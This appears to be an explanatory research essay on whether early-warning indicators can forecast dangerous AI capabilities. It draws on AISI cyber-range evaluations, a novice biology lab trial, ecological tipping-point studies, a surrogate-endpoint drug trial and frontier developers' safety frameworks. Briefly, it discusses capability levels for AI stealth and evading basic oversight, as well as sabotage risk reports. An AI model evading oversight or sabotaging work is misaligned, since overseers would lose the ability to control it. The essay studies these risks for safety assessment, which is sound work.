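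AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10. The models' performance was still improving at the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

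These results fit the simple chain surprisingly well. If every step had the same success rate and an attempt ended at the first failure, the average number of steps completed would be p + p² + … + p^32. Opus 4.6's average of 16 implies a success rate of 95.3% per step and Mythos Preview's average of 22 implies 97.6%, so the failure rate per step roughly halved. At these rates, the chain model predicts about two finishes in ten attempts for Opus 4.6 and between four and five for Mythos Preview, compared with the actual zero and three. A few hard steps late in the attack would explain why both fell short, but with only ten attempts each, the shortfall could also be chance, as could the improvement from three finishes to six.

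Partial progress gave some warning in this case. Counting only completed attacks would have given no warning before Mythos Preview, but counting steps showed that Opus 4.6 could already get halfway. However, step counts measure the behaviour of finished models, and AISI could collect them only because it had built the whole chain.

In tests of single skills, harder tasks separated the models that completed The Last Ones from the others better than easier tasks did. UC Today, a trade publication, reports that Mythos Preview scored over 85% on the easier "apprentice" tasks, about the same as Opus 4.6 and two OpenAI models that had not completed The Last Ones. For expert-level tasks, Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives scores of 71.4% for GPT-5.5, 68.6% for Mythos Preview, 52.4% for GPT-5.4 and 48.6% for Opus 4.7. At the time, only GPT-5.5 and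 Mythos Preview had completed The Last Ones. Four models are too few to establish a rule, but we would expect this result if completing the full chain of steps depends on the skills that the fewest models have.

An indicator based on AISI's six longest single tasks would have reached its maximum while the models could still improve at a composite task, the network attack. Mythos Preview solved all six single tasks, each estimated to take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt and with a small token budget. Yet the newer checkpoint failed to complete the network attack in 4 out of 10 attempts.

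A long chain can also keep testers from measuring the skill they most want to know about. AISI's second simulation, Cooling Tower, involves attacking industrial equipment. The first checkpoint of Mythos Preview failed the simulation because it got stuck in the ordinary computer network, not at the industrial controls, so AISI could not conclude that the model was bad at attacking industrial systems. The newer checkpoint completed the simulation in 3 of 10 attempts.

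Neither simulation had active defenders or penalized models for actions that would set off alerts. The tests did not require models to avoid detection, which might be the rarest of the skills needed in a real attack.

The most abrupt change came with Zero Energy, a harder simulation with stronger defences and no planted route to the target. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that its successor, GPT-6 Astra, completed all 11 runs that were not cut short, and that GPT-6.2 Astra completed all 12. AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the simulation, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

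AISI observed behaviour it had not seen on its earlier ranges. The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems, and built or repaired their own tools (Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026)). Much of this behaviour consists of combining skills, but that does not explain the whole result. AISI had also left the network's router misconfigured, which let the models skip the intended opening stage and reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The simulation also had automated protection but no security team, and AISI had disabled the models' safeguards.

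Still, AISI had spent years measuring cyber skills and five months building this test, and its forecast was wrong. Its forecasters had detailed results on single tasks and on two complete chains, but they could not predict when a model would finish a third, harder chain. A signal from a toy network with one skill seems unlikely to have helped them.

### Novices in a biology laboratory

A model can carry out every step of a cyberattack itself. Making a biological weapon with a model's help also depends on a person's skills, because a person has to do the laboratory work.

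In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested how much models help with such work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone (76 people) or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI (77 people). The models had no safety classifiers to block biological questions. Over eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked without instruction on tasks that resemble the steps in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether participants completed three of these tasks: growing human cells, assembling specified pieces of DNA, and producing a virus that laboratories use as a tool.

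| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| DNA assembly | 15.6% | 18.4% |
| Virus production | 18.2% | 11.8% |
| All three | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with models and five without completed all three. Models were already outperforming experts on written tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting, and people who knew this expected a large effect. In a companion survey, subject experts and skilled forecasters had predicted that 27% of the group with models and 12% of the group without would succeed.

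At 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers monitored, a larger share of participants got through with models than without. The exception was the final stage of DNA assembly. Models often gave participants incorrect sequences and reagents, and people without training may have been unable to spot the errors. The gains at nearly every stage produced no visible gain on the overall task, because most people failed at a stage where the models gave little help.

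The trial also suggests that people's successes on different tasks are not independent. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so if success were otherwise independent, the share completing all three tasks should equal the success rate for virus production multiplied by the rate for the third task. That gives 2.8% with models and 2.2% without, but the actual figures were two to three times as high. Some participants were evidently more able or more persistent than others and so succeeded at several tasks. Only nine participants completed everything, so the size of this effect is uncertain.

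The small numbers make the main comparison even less certain. The 95% confidence interval for the effect of access to models runs from a 76% reduction in the completion rate to a 2.6-fold increase. Hong and colleagues pooled the results from all the tasks and estimated that models make success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial is evidence against inferring success in the lab directly from a model's test scores, but these ranges are too wide for it to be good evidence that models are useless to novices.

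The study also doesn't measure whether participants could join the tasks together. The researchers gave them the DNA they needed for virus production, so nobody had to use the product of one task in the next. Participants also didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. A real project would require all of this, which suggests that fewer novices would complete one. On the other hand, the models dated from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues point out that newer systems built for biology make far fewer errors in sequence analysis, the kind of mistake that held back DNA assembly.

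If a developer had tracked an internal precursor of biological knowledge while training one of these models, it would have triggered a correct warning about the model's knowledge. It would have been little help in predicting whether a novice could now produce a virus, because that depended on factors outside the weights, including whether the novice noticed a wrong answer and how well they handled living cells. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

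### What an indicator would have to track

When a hazard requires many skills, the most informative indicator would track the necessary skill that the whole system is least likely to supply. Developers can look for that skill by providing the skills one at a time and checking how much the result improves. AISI plans to do a version of this with Zero Energy. Mathur reports that some future runs will start outside the network and others inside it. If a model usually succeeds from the inside and fails from the outside, gaining entry is the obstacle, and researchers would have a reason to look for an internal precursor of that skill. Similarly, in a biology trial, an expert could do the DNA assembly for some of the novices.

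An alarm for a common component skill, such as ordinary programming, would go off constantly, much as Howe's first rule went off when previous-token heads formed in networks that could never develop induction.

The scarcest component also changes. Once a new model masters that skill, another becomes the obstacle, and the old indicator is no longer useful. This can happen without any training if a user has the missing skill or a scaffold includes a tool that provides it. A developer would therefore have to repeat the search for each new model and each important way of using it.

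The ability to combine skills needs its own measurement. A tester could start a model at each step of a task in turn, multiply the success rates, and compare the product with the success rate in full attempts. A model that passes each of 32 steps 99% of the time should finish 72% of its attempts. If it finishes 20%, it is probably losing track of the plan, running out of budget or failing to recover from its mistakes. As that gap closes, the model can become able to complete the whole task without improving at any single step, so a developer who tracked only the separate skills would get no warning.

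Toy models could test whether an alarm based on both measurements works. Researchers could train small networks on a task that needs, say, eight skills and the ability to combine them, then block one requirement at a time. This would produce nine kinds of capability-blocked run, and a good alarm should stay silent in all of them. Howe's two-signal rule had to pass only a few kinds of blocked run, and it was for induction, which has one known precursor.

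## The record of early-warning signs in ecology and medicine

Nobody has followed an indicator from toy networks to a dangerous capability in a frontier model, so there is no record of how often such indicators are right. Ecologists and medical researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades. Ecologists derived signs of approaching collapse from theory and tested them first on laboratory populations, then on lakes and seas. Medical researchers often want to judge a drug by something they can measure within weeks, such as blood pressure, because counting deaths takes years.

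### Water fleas, yeast and a whole lake

Most of the ecological indicators are signs of critical slowing down, mainly rising variance and autocorrelation. Drake and Griffen (2010), in *Early warning signals of extinction in deteriorating environments*, tested four of them on laboratory populations of water fleas, gradually cutting the food supply of some populations and keeping it constant for others. The indicators signalled the approaching transition up to 110 days ahead, or about eight generations. The populations with constant food mattered a great deal to this result, because population sizes were still settling before the food cuts began, and the indicators did worse when calculated without a healthy population for comparison.

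Dai, Vorselen and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Generic Indicators for Loss of Resilience Before a Tipping Point* that the water fleas probably went through a continuous transition rather than a sudden collapse, and that nobody had located their tipping point by experiment. They designed a yeast experiment to address both problems. Yeast cells break down sucrose outside their own walls and share the product, so a dense population thrives where a sparse one dies out. Each day the researchers moved a small fraction of each population, such as one part in 750, into fresh sucrose. They repeated this at eight dilution levels with different starting densities, and so found where the population's stable state disappeared.

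They then measured fluctuations in at least 46 replicate populations over five days at each level. As the populations neared the tipping point, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) more than quadrupled. The time over which fluctuations stayed correlated rose from less than two days to more than a week. Skewness, another proposed warning sign, showed no systematic change.

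The replicates made these changes much easier to see. With 46 populations, a researcher can estimate the standard deviation on a single day to within about 10%, compared with about 35% from five independent readings of one population. Readings near a tipping point aren't independent, because each resembles the last, so a single population yields the least information when a warning would be most useful.

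Carpenter and colleagues (2011), in *Early Warnings of Regime Shifts*, tested the idea on a whole lake. They gradually added largemouth bass to a lake dominated by small fish and left a neighbouring lake alone. The bass reduced the number of small fish, which changed the plankton. Warning signs, including rising variance, appeared in measurements of algae more than a year before the food web had finished changing. This was an impressive result in a natural setting, but it came from one lake. The researchers were causing the change, so they knew which way the lake was heading, and they had the neighbouring lake for comparison.

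### Long records from lakes and seas

Burthe, Henrys and colleagues (2016), in *Do early warning indicators consistently predict non-linear change in long-term ecological data?*, tested variance and autocorrelation as warning signs in 126 monitoring records of organisms ranging from algae to seabirds. The records came from British lakes and the North Sea and covered 39 years on average. The researchers looked for turning points, where the long-term trend in an organism's numbers changed, and counted a warning as correct if a turning point followed within ten years.

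| Outcome | Variance (170 cases) | Autocorrelation (152 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Warning, then a turning point | 9% | 13% |
| Warning, no turning point | 53% | 47% |
| Turning point, no warning | 38% | 40% |

By these figures, about 15% of the variance warnings were correct, and about 80% of the turning points came without a warning. Autocorrelation did only slightly better.

The 53% and 47% are not false alarm rates, because the table leaves out every quiet period in which the indicator correctly gave no warning. The counts of whole records give a rough false alarm rate. Variance gave a warning at some point in 53 of the 91 records without a turning point (58%) and in 21 of the 35 with one (60%). For autocorrelation, the figures were 47% and 37%. The indicators therefore gave warnings about as often in records without a turning point as in records with one. This comparison may slightly understate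 their performance, since many of the records with turning points were yearly counts of predators, in which warnings are hard to detect.

In *Evaluating early-warning indicators of critical transitions in natural aquatic ecosystems*, Gsell, Scharfenberger and colleagues (2016) tested the indicators under more favourable conditions. They chose five lakes with well-documented sudden changes and used knowledge of each lake to decide what to measure. In 14 of the 16 records they analysed, at least one of four indicators changed in the expected direction before the shift.

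Chance would produce the same success rate. Two of the four indicators, autocorrelation and a related measure of slow fluctuations, agreed in every record, so there were effectively three. If each of the three were a coin toss, at least one would be right in seven-eighths of the records, or 14 of 16. Over all 64 tests, the indicators were right 56% of the time. Only three of the 64 trends stood out clearly from those in simulated data with no approaching transition. In 17 cases the warning was already present in the shortest stretch of data the researchers tried, so it would have given a manager little idea of when to expect the change.

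Marten Scheffer, an ecologist who had long looked for general warning signals, was not surprised. He told Wageningen University's magazine Resource (2017) that a shift can never be predicted because chance plays a part. He thought measurements could still show whether a system was losing its vitality, and said that he and his colleagues now spoke of "indicators of resilience". A lake manager can act on this weaker warning, for example by cutting pollution, without knowing when a collapse would come.

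The most thorough of these tests, by O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) in *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, used 44 records with a critical transition and 242 without one, from nine lakes. The researchers chose the data processing that gave each method its best results on the lakes with transitions. Even so, most indicators did no better than chance. The best group of methods, which combined data on several organisms, was right an estimated 59% of the time on monthly data and 71% on yearly data, but both uncertainty ranges included 50%.

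One version of a machine-learning model detected 92% of the approaching transitions in monthly data but also raised false alarms in 80% of the records with no transition ahead. About 15% of the records had a transition ahead, so an alarm would raise the probability of a transition only from 15% to 17%.

### Why the warnings failed

One explanation is that many of the changes were not critical transitions. O'Brien and colleagues classified the plant and animal plankton of each lake separately, and found critical transitions in only 4 of the 18 groups. An ecosystem can also change abruptly because its environment does, or because one unusual year pushes it out of a state that was still stable. Slowing down need not precede either. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the indicators also did poorly on the records classified as critical transitions, where the best group of methods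 averaged only 54%.

The strength of the warning also depends on the cause of the decline. In *Relation between stability and resilience determines the performance of early warning signals*, Dai, Korolev and Gore (2015) drove yeast populations to collapse by either increasing the daily dilution or reducing the sucrose. Variation rose in both cases, but for the same loss of resilience it rose more under dilution. Resilience here means the largest shock a population can survive, whereas variance and autocorrelation reflect how fast it recovers from small ones. These indicators therefore largely miss a stress that mainly reduces the size of the shock a population can survive and does little to slow its recovery. Some combinations of stresses even made populations recover faster while leaving them easier to wipe out. Someone who doesn't know what is stressing a lake therefore can't tell how safe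 it is from the absence of a warning.

Field data are also noisy and sparse. Burthe and colleagues cite simulations in which indicators did badly once noise reached levels typical of real ecosystems. Gsell and colleagues had measurements every two weeks or every month, but some plankton reproduce within days, so each monthly average covered several generations. This probably explains why autocorrelation was low or even negative in some lakes. Removing seasons and long-term trends helps, but O'Brien and colleagues found that the best method depended on the type of indicator, and a manager would have to choose a method before knowing which one works.

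Studying only systems that collapsed can make a useless indicator look good. Boettiger and Hastings (2012) simulated systems that were not approaching a tipping point in *Early warning signals and the prosecutor's fallacy*. Some collapsed anyway by chance, and among those, the usual indicators had risen beforehand more often than they should have. A system that leaves a stable state by chance usually has to drift a long way from it over many steps, and that drift looks like slow recovery.

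The fallacy is to confuse the share of collapses that had a warning with the share of warnings that are followed by a collapse. A grokking study that includes only networks that eventually grokked has the same flaw. Gsell and colleagues acknowledge that they had no control records from similar lakes that had no transition. Replicated experiments avoid the problem because researchers decide which populations to stress before knowing which will collapse.

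### Where ecological indicators helped

Indicators have done better when researchers knew what to measure. Clements and Ozgul (2016), in *Including trait-based early warning signals helps predict population collapse*, fed a single-celled predator at a steady rate, then changed its food supply in four different ways. Adding body size to the population counts improved predictions of collapse, presumably because underfed predators shrink before they die out. Cerini, Jackson and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate signals of population collapse in a high‐throughput ecological experiment*, gradually added a pollutant to populations of another single-celled organism and saw a predictable sequence of changes that included slower movement. These signs resemble precursors because they come from knowledge of how a particular kind of organism declines.

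The most encouraging field result is in *Reversal of a cyanobacterial bloom in response to early warnings* (Pace and colleagues, 2017). The researchers gradually added nutrients to a lake and stopped when two warning signs, variance and autocorrelation, passed limits set in advance. The algae soon fell back to about the level of an untreated lake, while another lake that kept receiving nutrients developed a large bloom. The researchers already knew that nutrients were the cause and could stop adding them.

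### Drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats

Medicine's version of an indicator is the surrogate endpoint, a measurement that stands in for an outcome patients care about, such as survival. Using one can shorten a trial by years. In the 1980s, doctors knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Some drugs suppressed the extra beats, so doctors expected them to save lives and prescribed them widely.

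The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this expectation. The researchers first gave each patient drugs to find one that suppressed the extra beats, and kept only the patients for whom one worked. The surrogate had therefore already improved in everyone who entered the main trial. They then randomly assigned these patients to continue the drug or switch to a placebo.

*Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reported that two of the drugs suppressed the warning sign but more than doubled the risk of death. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs (8.3%) had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

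Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials*, had already set out what a surrogate would need in order to replace the real outcome. A test of whether the treatment affects the surrogate should also be a valid test of whether it affects the outcome. In the form that statisticians usually give, his criteria require that the treatment affect both the surrogate and the outcome, and that the surrogate be related to the outcome. The last criterion is much harder to meet. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the outcome, then

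P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

This means that once we know a patient's surrogate value, also knowing which treatment they received doesn't help us predict their outcome. The treatment's whole effect on the outcome has to show up in the surrogate.

An invented example shows why a correlation among patients isn't enough. Suppose that 10% of untreated patients with frequent extra beats die within a year, compared with 4% of those with few. Suppose also that a drug eliminates the extra beats but has a separate toxic effect that adds eight percentage points to everyone's risk. Treated patients with few extra beats then die at a rate of 12%, rather than the 4% the correlation suggested. Any treated patients who still have frequent extra beats die at a rate of 18%, so extra beats predict death as well as before, even though the drug is killing people. Extra beats fail Prentice's last criterion, because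 patients with equally few of them have a 12% risk on the drug and a 4% risk off it.

### Many trials instead of many patients

Checking the last criterion for a drug requires a trial that measures the real outcome, and by the end of that trial nobody needs the surrogate for that drug. The result may also not hold for the next drug, which could have a different toxic effect. For this reason, statisticians and regulators look for agreement across many trials. Buyse and colleagues (2000) proposed a method that treats each trial as a single observation and asks how well a treatment's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on the outcome. In simple form,

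effect on outcome = a + b × effect on surrogate + error

Twenty trials with a thousand patients each provide 20,000 observations for studying the correlation between surrogate and outcome, but only 20 for fitting this equation.

Some surrogates pass such a test. Sargent and colleagues (2005) combined 18 trials of chemotherapy after colon cancer surgery, with 20,898 patients in total. A treatment's effect on cancer-free survival at three years had a correlation of 0.92 with its effect on overall survival at five years. US regulators have approved drugs for this use based on the earlier measurement. All 18 trials tested treatments based on the same older drug, fluorouracil, so the result is much weaker evidence about drugs that work differently.

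Regulators also accept less certain surrogates for some purposes. The US accelerated approval programme allows a drug for a serious disease to reach patients based on a surrogate that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but the drug's maker usually has to run further trials to confirm that benefit.

### How far the comparison extends to AI

In ecology and medicine, an indicator's success in controlled studies did not establish how well it would perform outside them. Some indicators were useful, mostly where researchers understood the cause of the change, had cases without the change for comparison, or had seen the relation between indicator and outcome hold under many different treatments.

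Medicine's distinction between patients and trials applies to training runs. Measuring an indicator at a thousand checkpoints of one run is something like taking a thousand readings from a single trial. Fifty runs that differ only in their random seeds are closer to fifty patients on the same drug. A new training recipe is the equivalent of a new drug, and some indicators have already failed when the recipe changed. Weight size, for example, failed as an indicator in Howe's altered grokking runs.

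CAST is a closer parallel when a developer adjusts training until an indicator looks safe, because the drugs in the trial also acted on the warning sign itself. When a developer only monitors the indicator, the ecological record is a better guide.

AI researchers have a large advantage over ecologists because they can record a training run as often as they like and run it again. They can restart a network from a checkpoint many times, with and without a change, which ecologists cannot do with a lake. This gives them the kind of replicates that made the yeast experiment clear. By recording often, they can also avoid sparse sampling, one of the main problems in the lake records.

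Frontier AI developers mostly lack this advantage. Ecologists could test their indicators on decades of data from the same lakes, and the 18 colon cancer trials shared a drug, but a frontier developer may have only a handful of earlier models to compare, each trained differently.

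## What safety frameworks now use as early warning

Frontier developers have few earlier models to learn from, but they must still decide when to test a new one and when to strengthen its safeguards. Their safety frameworks describe how they do this. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) are the policies of two leading companies. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* is a template for developers whose models are behind the frontier. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes its member companies' practices in *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025).

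| Document | What is measured | When | Margin | What follows an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Performance on tests of specific threats, plus expert judgement | Before a new frontier model's first outside release, and again if a later version is much more capable | A "safety buffer" with no stated size | Experts assess the risk and the company writes a response plan |
| Anthropic | Whatever evidence bears on each threshold, with no fixed tests | Every 3 to 6 months, and when a model is significantly more capable | None stated | Stronger protections, with a promise to delay only in some circumstances |
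| METR | Benchmark scores, then tasks that a dangerous model would have to be able to do | During development, then at every fourfold rise in effective compute or every 6 months | Scores well below those of human experts | Stricter rules, and a halt if safeguards aren't ready |
| Frontier Model Forum | Prediction error and benchmark scores | During training, at some companies | None stated | More thorough tests, then tighter security if they confirm the concern |

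None of these documents uses a measurement from inside the network as a trigger. The closest is prediction error, which developers track during training, but it measures the model's output. Anthropic plans to use interpretability (the study of a network's internal mechanisms) when it assesses how its models tend to behave, but this checks a trained model rather than forecasting a new ability. The Forum mentions analyzing model internals only as a promising direction for future work.

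This finding covers only what companies have published. A developer could be tracking internal indicators privately, and both company policies allow this. Google DeepMind's policy, for example, lets its alarms draw on "other sources of information". But no published commitment depends on an indicator of the kind researchers have tested on grokking or induction heads, so those indicators' failures don't weaken the published commitments. Better warning is still needed. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* lists the possibility that capabilities change suddenly with scale among the limitations of its misalignment assessment.

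### Easier versions of the dangerous task

Google DeepMind's main thresholds are its critical capability levels. Each is the minimum set of capabilities that a model would need to cause severe harm by one of the main foreseeable routes. The company uses what it calls early warning evaluations to estimate how close a model is to a level, and it sets an alert threshold below that level. The alert should come early enough that no model reaches the critical level before the next full assessment, so the lead time needed depends on how often the company runs these assessments.

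In April 2026 the company added a set of lower levels for harm that would be significant but not severe. One of them covers stealth and situational awareness, a model's ability to get around basic oversight and to discover and use details of the setting it is running in. A model would probably need both abilities before it could seriously undermine human control, so they resemble a precursor, although testers look for them in the model's behaviour.

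METR's template explains why an easier task can be informative. The developer looks for a task that is a prerequisite for the dangerous capability, so a model that can't do the task very likely lacks the capability. The developer then has to show that the model fails even after a serious effort to make it succeed, including fine-tuning, scaffolding and tools.

Here the developer relies on the absence of an alarm, so a missed danger could have serious consequences. A test can miss a danger because the task was not really a prerequisite. The Forum gives the example of a model that is bad at devising new biological threats but helps an attacker in some way that nobody tested. A test can also miss a danger because something else supplies the missing skill, such as a second model or a tool released after the test. Google DeepMind tries to allow for this by testing with the scaffolding and inference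 compute that later systems are likely to have. How well such tests work depends on whether experts have identified the right obstacles, and experiments on toy models provide no evidence about that.

One of Google DeepMind's levels would come too late to act as a warning, because a model reaches it only once the company's use of that model has substantially accelerated AI development. Any warning has to come from the alert threshold below it. For this level, the company may also use records of how much AI is accelerating its own research. It reasons that outsiders are unlikely to put much more effort into automating AI research than it does, so its own experience should be a fair guide to what its models can do.

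### General ability

Developers can also watch for a rise in general ability, on the assumption that dangerous skills tend to come with it. Under METR's template, a developer sets limits on ordinary benchmarks of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, and on cheap tests related to particular hazards. On one of these tests, which asks about laboratory procedures, human experts scored 79% and OpenAI's o1-preview, a 2024 model, scored 73%. The developer would set the limit for this test well below both scores. If a model exceeded the limit on any one benchmark, stricter rules would apply.

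An alarm like this gives a small developer plenty of warning, but it is no use at the frontier, where models passed such scores long ago. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial also suggests that the alarm would often be false, since models that beat experts on written tests did not clearly help novices complete the main tasks. False alarms matter little in METR's template because an alarm at first leads only to more testing.

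The Forum describes indicators that developers can follow during training. The simplest is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss. Developers compare a new model's perplexity and benchmark scores with those of earlier models and look more closely if the new model departs from the pattern. Some companies have begun to build dashboards that show these numbers in real time, though the Forum says this isn't yet established practice.

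Perplexity can miss rare skills, just as the average loss can in Michaud and colleagues' model. Benchmarks can detect skills they test, but the Forum notes that they may not be informative until the model has been fine-tuned. It adds that nobody can yet reliably predict how a gain on a particular benchmark will translate into real-world capability.

The Forum also describes developers using these indicators to reduce testing. If a model appears to be only a small improvement, they may shorten the assessment or begin a limited release while tests continue. They usually skip the full assessment for models they expect to remain well behind the frontier. Reducing testing is sensible for a small model trained by a familiar method, but riskier for a frontier model, which might have gained a dangerous skill that does not show up in these indicators.

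### Compute and the calendar

Effective compute is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so a better training method counts as extra compute. In the first version of its framework, from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to run a new evaluation at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's original policy also had a sixfold buffer, which required a model to look safe enough that a sixfold increase in effective compute would not take it past a threshold.

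Anthropic dropped the sixfold figure in October 2024. In its public log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) explains that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish the buffer, and that it could not make such predictions confidently with its techniques. It had used rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, but it warned that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

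METR's template sets a shorter interval: a developer must repeat the full evaluation whenever effective compute has grown fourfold, and at least every six months. Before each increase in scale, the developer must also argue that the next model won't pass a hazardous threshold without the necessary safeguards, and a third party must approve the argument. A fourfold increase is close to the furthest ahead that Snell and colleagues could predict the arrival of a new ability, even on harmless tasks.

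Anthropic's current schedule depends mostly on the calendar, and a fixed interval gives less protection when progress speeds up. In an example from the policy, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, or threefold in six months. One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that doubles the rate of progress. In the same example, that would mean 81-fold growth in a year, so the six months between reports would cover a ninefold increase instead of a threefold one, when the company most needed warning.

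Anthropic partly covers this gap with extra reports. It publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. For models used only inside the company, it does so within 30 days of determining that one could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. But the company has to notice the change first. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add thresholds for automated research that come earlier or are easier to measure, and an internal indicator that worked could provide one.

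### What developers do after an alarm

When a model reaches one of Google DeepMind's alert thresholds, the company consults experts, assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan, which usually involves stronger security or limits on how people can use the model. If the company judges that the risk is acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead.

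Moving the threshold is reasonable after a false alarm, but it makes the alarm's record harder to judge. If a company raises the threshold whenever a model passes it, the alarm will never appear to have missed anything. Outsiders could assess the alarm only if the company published every alert and its reasons for each change to the threshold. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review of the latest update, describes the framework as improved but still reliant on internal judgement, with limited external accountability.

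Anthropic has narrowed its commitment to pause. It originally committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Under the current policy, it promises a delay only in certain situations, such as when it has or will soon have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

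It has also become harder to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but it acknowledged that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. It therefore published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, a step otherwise required only if the model had crossed the threshold. Treating a doubtful case as if the model had crossed the threshold is a cautious way to handle a weak indicator, but a developer can do this only if it can afford the extra safeguards.

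Developers can take precautions without an early-warning indicator. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic delayed pre-training of its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said no incident had prompted the decision.

The law now refers to these frameworks. In the European Union, companies can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing its code of practice for general-purpose models. Signatories must give regulators a framework that meets specified criteria for managing risk. California requires large frontier developers to publish their frameworks and can fine them up to $1 million for each violation. Companies still write the frameworks themselves, so regulators can enforce little if the triggers are vague.

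### How outside assessors rate the frameworks

The most detailed outside assessment is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%. A framework combining the best provisions from all 12 would have scored 54%.

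One criterion was whether a company accounts for later enhancements, such as fine-tuning and scaffolding, when it assesses a model. Anthropic and Microsoft scored highest, at 50% each, while seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. Microsoft had committed to re-evaluate models at least every six months to check for progress in such enhancements.

Scores for how often companies evaluate their models were similarly uneven. Anthropic scored 100% because it specified both a time interval and an increase in compute, and the South Korean company Naver scored 90%. Seven companies again scored 10% or less. Companies did somewhat better at explaining how they would bring out a model's full ability during a test. OpenAI scored 90%, although five companies scored zero.

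These scores involve some subjective judgement, and they measure written commitments, so a company may do more or less than it has promised. Some are out of date because Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since published new versions of their frameworks. For example, Anthropic's perfect score for evaluation frequency was for a rule that is no longer in its policy. The low scores for later enhancements are still a serious concern, because post-training and scaffolding can add a lot to a model's capabilities.

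### The designation of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework distinguishes High from Critical capability. In the version Stelling and colleagues rated, the company committed to halt further development at the Critical level if its safeguards were inadequate. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was going to rewrite its safety rules, so this commitment may change.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, which it had not yet released, had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. According to Reuters, the company paused any internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it designated Astra as Critical, its first model to reach that level in cybersecurity.

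The two announcements required different evidence. OpenAI could say that it was unable to rule out the Critical level once its tests no longer showed that the model was safely below it. To designate the model as Critical, OpenAI had to conclude that the model had reached that level or was close enough to treat as if it had. Both decisions could be based on tests of the model itself, without forecasting. Astra's results on Zero Energy, AISI's hardest simulated network, show how clear such evidence can be.

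The announcements were 25 days apart, but this gap was not necessarily lead time in the sense used for toy models. Astra already existed on 7 August and may well have had the capability by then. If so, the warning came after the capability had appeared, and the 25 days were the time OpenAI took to classify the model. The warning was still useful, because OpenAI could restrict its own staff's use of the model and prepare safeguards before release.

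An earlier warning would have been most useful for risks that don't depend on release. The Forum notes that a model can be dangerous during training if someone steals its weights, or if it can take unexpected actions in a controlled setting. With some weeks' warning, OpenAI could have tightened security before the model gained the capability. It could also have booked outside testers, or delayed the next stage of training until its controls were ready. A warning that Astra might become Critical "at some point" would have added much less, since OpenAI already had a threshold for that possibility.

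Nobody has shown that an internal indicator could have given this warning. It would have had to do better than running cyber tests on each checkpoint, which OpenAI could do without knowing the mechanism. The case for an internal indicator is strongest early in training, when a model can't yet follow instructions well enough for a test to be informative. But researchers have not identified an internal precursor for the skills that Astra showed on Zero Energy, such as designing experiments.

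## What evidence would justify trusting an indicator

Even if researchers identified a precursor for a skill such as designing experiments, a developer would still need to know how much to trust an alarm based on it. The developer couldn't learn this from frontier runs alone, because it would take too many of them. Suppose 5% of frontier training runs cross a dangerous-capability threshold. An indicator would have to catch 29 crossings in a row for researchers to be 95% confident that it catches at least 90% of them, and 29 crossings would take about 580 frontier runs. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from models with roughly 1 to 10 billion weights, which researchers can afford to train dozens of times.

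Each study of these models should test one way the inference from toy networks can fail. Before they start, the researchers should write down which result would count as failure.

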